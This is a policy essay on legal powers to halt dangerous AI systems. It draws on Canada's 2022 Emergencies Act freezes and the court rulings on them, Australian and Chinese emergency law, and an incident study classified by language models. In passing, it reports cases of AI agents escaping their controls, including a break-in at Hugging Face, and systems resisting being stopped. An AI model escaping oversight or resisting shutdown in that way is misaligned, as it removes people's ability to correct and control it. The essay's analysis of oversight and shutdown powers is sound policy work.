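The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) gives a day-by-day account of the convoy protests. The convoy reached Ottawa on 28 January to protest against Covid-19 rules, including a new vaccination requirement for truck drivers crossing the border. Other protesters blocked several border crossings. The government declared a public order emergency on 14 February. The next day it banned the blockades and ordered banks, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to freeze the accounts of anyone taking part.

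Between 15 and 23 February, the federal police gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and organisations, and the institutions froze about 257 accounts. Public Safety Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), a briefing note, instead lists 246 frozen "financial products", while a finance official quoted by openparliament.ca gave a figure of about 280, worth roughly C$8 million. Police cleared Ottawa's streets between 17 and 21 February, making 196 arrests. The government revoked the declaration on 23 February, nine days after making it.

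The freezes resemble an order to cut off an AI developer's computing power. The government did not have to find each truck driver, because it could order the companies that held their money to freeze it. It could similarly order a cloud provider to stop serving a developer that refused to cooperate. The Act also protects people who provide services under an emergency order from damages claims if they act in good faith, which would reassure a provider worried about being sued.

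The freezes were also somewhat chaotic. According to The Logic's *Feds announced crackdown on blockade financing without the measures*, the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, said banks could freeze accounts "as of today" before the government had produced the rules. Public Safety Canada then said in a note that only the financial institutions had discretion to freeze accounts, while the Canadian Bankers Association told a House of Commons committee that the order legally obliged banks to act. Both were partly right, since banks had to freeze participants' accounts but also had to work out who the participants were.

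A halt order could cause the same confusion if it required cloud providers to stop "dangerous" training runs but left them to decide which runs were dangerous. Naming the developer and the run in the order would avoid most of that confusion.

### Four years of review

The Act requires a public inquiry after every use. In February 2023 Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the government had met what he called the "very high threshold", according to the Western Standard. He thought the freezes had probably shrunk the protests before the police moved in. But The Canadian Press' *Inquiry into Emergencies Act rules measures applied under law were mostly justified* (2023) reports that he found the freezes had also affected people the government never meant to target. Some people with joint accounts had struggled to pay for prescriptions.

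In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court reached the opposite conclusion about the threshold, holding that there had been no national emergency and that economic harm was not serious violence, according to JURIST's *Federal court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024). In January 2026 three appeal judges unanimously agreed with him. They also found that the ban on assemblies had infringed freedom of expression, and that making banks disclose customers' information without a warrant had infringed the right against unreasonable searches.

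The appeal court rejected the government's argument that making critical infrastructure unusable was as dangerous as damaging it and should count as serious violence to property. It reasoned that this reading could let a government declare an emergency whenever protesters blocked a pipeline or railway. It also held that violence against people means bodily harm. If an AI model locked a hospital's computers, the building and equipment would remain intact, so the government might have to show that patients were being hurt or were likely to be. These limits on declaring a public order emergency would apply even if nobody sued.

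The government also failed to meet the requirement that no other law be sufficient. On 11 February, an Ontario court had granted an injunction against the blockade of the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest crossing to the United States, and police cleared the blockade two days later. Canadian Lawyer's *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act* reports that the judges thought the authorities had also dealt effectively with the Alberta blockade before the declaration. A government facing a dangerous AI model would have fewer ordinary laws to use, but it would still need to show that it had looked for them.

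The government's evidence was weak too. CSIS had never assessed the protests as a threat to the security of Canada. On the day of the declaration, the country's top civil servant asked for another threat assessment, but nobody prepared one, according to passages of the judgment quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026). The more detailed assessment promised "under separate cover" in a memorandum to the prime minister did not exist in writing. The head of the federal police believed the police had not yet exhausted their existing powers, but did not get to tell the ministers and officials advising the prime minister.

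The judges wanted "compelling and credible information", and criticised the government for speculating about what might happen if the protests continued. Scenario A would be hard to defend against that criticism, because the case for stopping a training run is a prediction. But repeatable test results are much better evidence than the vague, unsourced reports the government used in 2022, and a written assessment from technical experts would help show that the prediction was reasonable. If the government's own experts thought the model was safe, ministers would have to explain why they disagreed.

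The government has appealed, arguing that the judges were "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" and that their approach "neuters the Act", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The hindsight argument is not persuasive on the missing assessment, which was already missing on 14 February. The government has a better point about how much leeway judges should give ministers in a fast-moving crisis. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Deadlines for written arguments run until May 2027.

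### An order that fails too late to matter

The first challenger went to court on 17 February 2022, three days after Canada's emergency declaration, and there were three more applications by 23 February. One challenger's request to suspend the measures came up at a hearing on 25 February, but the government had already revoked them. The government asked the Federal Court to dismiss the challenges because there was nothing left to decide, but the court heard them to give future governments guidance. The first judgment came almost two years after the declaration, and the appeal judgment almost four.

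If the cabinet had used the same powers to halt a training run, the machines would have stayed off for all nine days, and the later rulings could not have changed that. The Canadian case is therefore weak evidence that litigation would prevent a halt, though it shows that a government can lose badly in court afterwards.

An AI developer might do better in court than the protesters did. It could hire lawyers within the hour and cite losses of millions of dollars a day when seeking interim relief. Canadian judges can move quickly, as they did with the Ambassador Bridge injunction. A halt might also have to last for months, giving the courts far more time to intervene than they had in 2022.

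Later rulings can also discourage governments from using the power again. If a cabinet considered a halt order in 2027, its lawyers would tell it that its predecessor had lost in two courts, and it might wait for stronger evidence or choose a weaker law. That caution could be healthy in response to a protest, but dangerous if an AI system will do more harm while ministers wait.

### Australia's red-tape law

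Canada's federal cabinet can command private companies once it has declared an emergency. Declaring an emergency gives Australia's federal government much less power, so Australia is a good place to test the complaint that emergency laws are too narrow.

Australia's federal government had no general emergency law until December 2020, when Parliament passed the National Emergency Declaration Act. Before then, declaring a national emergency would "at best be symbolic", according to Australian Emergency Law's *What is a 'national emergency'?* (2019), a legal blog post written during that summer's bushfires.

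Under the 2023 text of Australia's *National Emergency Declaration Act 2020* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2020), the prime minister must be satisfied that an emergency has recently occurred, is occurring or "is likely to occur", in Australia or abroad. The emergency must also be causing, or be likely to cause, nationally significant harm, which includes deaths, damage to infrastructure and disruption to an essential service. "Likely to occur" is easier to meet than Britain's "about to occur", so scenario A would cause fewer problems. A declaration can last three months, and the government can extend it repeatedly. Parliament cannot disallow it.

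However, the powers that follow a declaration are mostly administrative. Ministers can relax legal requirements about signatures, witnesses, identity checks and reports to government. The prime minister can demand information from government departments and agencies, but not from an AI company. Australian Emergency Law's *Federal Parliament passes the National Emergency Declaration Bill 2020* (2020) points out that the Act does not let the Commonwealth lead the response or direct the states, and describes the Act's purpose as removing "red tape". A prime minister who declared an emergency over a rogue model could not use the Act to make its developer switch the model off.

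The Act also lists more than thirty provisions of other laws under which a declaration has legal effect, on subjects including airport curfews, patents and dumping at sea. According to the NSW Liberals' *National Emergency Declaration Bill*, one of them requires telecommunications companies to give governments whatever help is reasonably necessary, such as sending emergency alerts.

The Australian Parliament wrote a much stronger emergency power into the Biosecurity Act 2015. It lets the federal health minister issue orders that override other Acts, as the Australian Constitution Centre (2024) explains, and the government relied on it during Covid-19. But it is available only in a human biosecurity emergency. If terrorists used an AI model to create a virus, the minister could respond to the outbreak, but a court might doubt that the power extended to the model.

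### State powers and critical infrastructure

Australia's states and territories have the general powers of compulsion that the federal Act lacks. When Victoria declared a state of disaster over Covid-19 in August 2020, Australian Emergency Law's *State of disaster declared in Victoria* (2020) confirmed that the declaration gave the state government enforceable powers. If a dangerous training run were under way in Melbourne, Victoria's government might have more general emergency power over the data centre than the prime minister would. But its authority ends at the state border, so a developer with machines in Sydney could move the work there. State officials are also less likely to know what federal intelligence agencies have learned about the model.

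The Commonwealth's best tool is the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which is also on the federal list. Section 35AB lets the home affairs minister authorise action when a cyber incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent, affects a critical asset and seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security. Officials can then order a company to provide information, or to do or stop doing something. As a last resort, the government's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, can intervene directly in the company's computers. The minister must first be satisfied that no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response, a test similar to Canada's requirement that no other law suffice.

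The Act covers the data storage and processing sector, so its powers can reach commercial data centres and cloud providers. In scenario B, officials could direct the data centre to disconnect a model that was breaking into hospital systems, and the cyber agency could step in if the company was unable or unwilling to act. This power to step in is stronger than a fine because it does not depend on the company's cooperation.

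The Act is much less useful in scenario A. A developer training a model on machines it has a right to use is not attacking anybody's computers. If tests showed that the model was about to break out, officials could argue that a cyber incident was imminent, but the risk that a model might help someone make a weapon after its release would not qualify. Amendments in 2024 extended the directions power to other kinds of serious incident, but the incident must still affect a critical asset, and an ordinary training run is hard to describe as such an incident.

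The complaint about narrowness is therefore correct for Australia's general emergency statute but overstated for Australian law as a whole. These conclusions about AI are readings of the statutes, not settled law, because the blog posts on the declaration Act are about bushfires and the pandemic. The Act's structure has changed little, as the May 2026 version on the Federal Register of Legislation has the same section headings.

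### China's plan for AI emergencies

China includes AI in its general emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a National Emergency Response Plan from February 2025 that lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

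The plan partly settles whether officials may treat an AI incident as an emergency, a question that remains open in Britain and Canada. But it mentions AI in a list of subjects that need monitoring and prevention, and an AI emergency might require the power to order someone to stop, which watching for earthquakes does not.

As Zhang and colleagues explain, China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, broadly prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The law also lets the authorities in charge of a response close premises and suspend business activities that could make a disaster or accident worse. That wording might support an order to shut down a model in scenario B, but officials would first have to decide that a software failure counted as an accident under the law. They would also have to decide who was in charge, since the city where the data centre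 stands, the internet regulator and the industry ministry could all have a claim.

A national standards committee, TC260, issued more detailed guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and suggest what to do in each of the four phases. RAND's researchers had found no agreed threshold at which an AI incident should trigger an emergency response, and China's severity levels are an attempt to supply one. However, the guidelines only advise AI service providers on how to prepare and respond, and don't give officials the power to overrule them.

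Zhang and colleagues propose suspending access to dangerous models, both for the public and inside the developer, as one measure for the response phase. But their examples are of companies acting on their own. They also suggest that cloud providers could cut off the computing power a rogue model needs to spread. They do not identify an official who could order either step, or say whether such an order could end a training run.

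Zhang and colleagues concentrate instead on preventing emergencies. They want regulators to make developers adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company says in advance what precautions it will take if a model reaches a specified dangerous ability. They acknowledge that these policies mainly serve the prevention and monitoring phases, and that responding to an emergency needs other measures.

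Chinese regulators have more control over a model's release. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public-facing generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and pass a security assessment before offering them. Even when there is no emergency, a regulator can keep such a model off the market by refusing to approve it. But the rules do not cover a model still in training, so they are little help in scenario A. The required tests have focused mostly on content and discrimination, although a 2024 draft standard mentioned models that copy themselves or help to make biological weapons.

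Chinese regulators acted quickly in early 2026 against an AI system already in use. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had spread through the country's technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators then restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security.

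The restrictions applied to organisations already under state authority. A similar order would reach further in China than in most countries, because the state owns so many large companies, but it would not stop private users from running copies of the software. The same problem arises in scenario C, where a harmful model runs from open weights and no single company can withdraw it.

A Chinese developer would probably not ask a senior official for the legal basis of an instruction. Unclear powers may therefore matter less in China than in countries where companies routinely sue the government. They would still matter if two agencies each assumed the other was in charge, or if a city government wanted to protect a successful local company. China's government has repeatedly said it is drafting AI legislation, and Zhang and colleagues think a law could give emergency preparedness a firmer basis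 than technical standards can.

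## What was missing when harmful AI was not stopped: a study of 1,400 incidents

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez started from some 1,400 reported incidents in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm, whereas lawyers usually judge an emergency power by reading the statute and imagining an incident. Perez asked what had stopped each system and, where nothing had, whether the obstacle was a lack of technology or of legal authority. The distinction matters for a halt order because a statute can give officials authority on the day they need it, but not the technology to stop a system if nobody has built it.

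### How Perez classified the incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit organisation. It covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Perez took the catalogue as it stood in May 2026, set aside 80 incidents to develop the questions, and later dropped 187 more because AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

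Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each incident from the database's summary and up to eight reports about it, without seeing each other's answers. Perez then settled their disagreements, partly by hand and partly by fixed rules.

In this study, a "stop" means that something interrupted the system: an automatic cutoff, a company's decision, a cutoff by a cloud provider or platform, or an order from a court or agency. Apologies and lawsuits do not count, nor does withdrawing the system after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop. Perez does record one for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after a car killed a pedestrian. It is unclear why the study treats the two cases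 differently.

The models also classified each incident by whether a stop had been available, meaning that somebody could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power. If a stop was possible but not available, they labelled the gap technical if somebody would first have had to build the technology, and legal if the means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to make someone else use them.

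### How reliable the answers are

The two models agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what had stopped the system, and in only 60% on whether a stop had been available. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For these three questions it was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. There is no agreement figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap, the finding that matters most for emergency law.

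Perez fixed the questions before the models started on the 1,400 incidents, but set the rules for settling disagreements only after both models had finished and Perez had looked at their disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. Perez registered these rules publicly before applying them to the whole set, and most of them settle doubtful cases against Perez's own argument.

Two models can also agree and both be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors. Perez's check is consistent with this. Perez re-read 24 difficult incidents on which Claude and Codex had agreed, and changed the answer in five.

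There is some evidence on the other side. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that uses a language model to classify the same database, reports that its model matches the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts match each other. However, its model classifies the kind and severity of harm, which news reports usually make clear. They are much less likely to mention whether anyone had the legal power to intervene.

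### Who stopped the systems

Perez found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. The figure is 83% among the incidents that both models classified the same way, so disagreements between the models don't explain the result.

The 80% figure is not the chance that a dangerous AI system will keep running, because the database collects things that went wrong and is less likely to include cases where a stop prevented the harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* also warns that reporting is voluntary and that patterns in the data are only indicative. In some cases there was hardly time to stop the system, as when a Tesla drives under a lorry and does its damage within a second or two.

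In the other 241 incidents, the company responsible stopped the system 76 times, government agencies 58 times, courts 41 times, and cloud providers or platforms 34 times. Automatic cutoffs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it only 32 times.

The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is the closest of Perez's examples to an emergency halt order. Flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, European regulators followed a day later, and the US Federal Aviation Administration acted on 13 March, all before anyone had established the cause. The US order took effect immediately, except that aircraft already in the air could finish their flights.

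The American regulator used an emergency power in aviation law, which does not mention AI. A general law can therefore be used to stop an automated system immediately and on preliminary evidence, provided that the industry already has a regulator. Britain and the United States have no comparable regulator for AI developers.

The order also had no end date. The regulator lifted it in November 2020, once it had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. An open-ended order suits a dangerous machine better than one that expires after thirty days, as Britain's emergency regulations do.

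Halting a whole industry is harder for a government to justify. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the order with another to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the first order. A government that responded to one dangerous training run by halting all of them could expect the same objection from every other developer. If it lost in court, it might still be able to continue the halt by issuing a new order, as the Interior Department did.

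### Missing authority or missing technology

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. The 972 incidents without a stop divide as follows.

| Why nothing stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use them or compel their use | 506 | 52% |
| Somebody could have stopped it and did not | 340 | 35% |
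| Somebody would first have had to build the technology | 126 | 13% |

The gap was therefore legal in 80% of the 632 incidents with a gap of either kind. It was legal in 92% of cases of economic harm, 90% of cases of harm to society and 83% of cases involving harmful information, but in only 20% of cases of physical harm. It was legal in 14% of cases involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little human supervision.

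The overall figure depends heavily on how deepfakes are classified. Perez instructed the models to record a legal gap whenever the harm came from AI-generated content spread through online platforms, reasoning that the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove it. In 249 of the 506 legal gaps, both models cited that instruction. If those 249 were counted as technical gaps instead, on the ground that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez tested a smaller change, affecting 78 cases, which lowered the share to 68%. The contrast with physical harm would probably remain even with the larger change, but it would be much weaker.

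Some of the other legal gaps are debatable too. For example, American courts kept using COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, after researchers documented racial disparities in its scores. Perez attributes this to the lack of any institution set up to review or withdraw the software. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to COMPAS and upheld its use in sentencing, with some cautions. That looks more like a court deciding not to intervene than a lack of authority.

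The finding that autonomous systems usually lack a technical means of stopping can't simply be applied to a model in a data centre, because most of the technical gaps have little to do with that setting. Of the 30 gaps among agentic systems, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. In a typical case, in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver died. The missing technology was a system that could recognise the trailer in time to brake. Scenario A, the dangerous training run, poses no such problem, because the developer's engineers can end the run with the tools they already use.

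### How far the incidents are from emergencies

Few of these incidents would have justified emergency powers. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) counts about 1,500 incidents in a later version of the same database. Only 314 mainly concern the safety, failures or limitations of an AI system, while 567 involve malicious users, 243 discrimination or toxic content, and 196 misinformation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes around half of all reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images.

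Not all of the 506 legal gaps are failures of emergency law. A faked video can ruin somebody's life, but no minister could plausibly declare a national emergency over it, and nobody would expect the Defense Production Act or the Civil Contingencies Act to get it removed. The missing law in such a case is an ordinary one, like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025. It gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent once the person shown in them complains.

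The study did not test whether emergency law would have worked. Claude and Codex judged each incident from reports about it, not from the statutes of the country where it happened. If the reports didn't mention an emergency power, the models had little reason to treat one as available. The study may therefore have understated how often legal authority was available in the few severe incidents.

The catalogue also contains few of the cases that emergency planners most need. Agentic systems account for 120 of the 1,213 incidents, and Perez found only two in which a system resisted being stopped. The May 2026 snapshot predates several more relevant cases. According to LawAI (2026), a research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed that summer that AI agents had escaped their controls. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company ended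 with its own defences.

The study gives some support to the view that planning matters more than new law. In 340 incidents, somebody had the means and the authority to stop the system but didn't. That number may be too high, because Perez's rules put many disputed cases in this group. The two models had disagreed in 273 of the 972 incidents about whether a stop was available or merely possible, often because a company could have switched off its own system but had no duty to. A halt order is useful in that situation because it requires the company to switch the system off.

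### What AI laws leave out

Perez's survey found binding requirements to stop a system in seven of forty AI laws, standards and policies, but that proportion may understate how far the law has considered the problem. The forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, which mainly make companies disclose that the user is talking to a machine and refer suicidal users to crisis services. They also include three international texts, four technical standards and five sets of commitments by AI companies. Of the remaining fifteen instruments, all national or regional, seven have a binding stop requirement.

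The seven are still weak. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but the button is for the person who oversees the system for the organisation using it. No public authority can order that person to press it. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would end sales of a dangerous model in Europe but would not stop the developer from training the next one.

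South Korea comes closest to having a halt order. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer to carry out an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the developer must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the law does not say which agency should lead. It also allows the government only to recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an official could order the shutdown of a system that has no such function.

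None of the seven applies to the servers, chips or power supply that an AI system depends on. Perez concludes that emergency legislation should give an agency power over this infrastructure. AI law does have this gap, but Perez left out laws written for other purposes, and general laws in Britain and Australia can already apply to data centres. Britain, Canada and Australia also had no binding AI statute for Perez to include.

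Emergency powers could be easier to use if no AI regulator has the power to order a halt, because their use under both the British and Canadian Acts depends on whether other laws would be enough.
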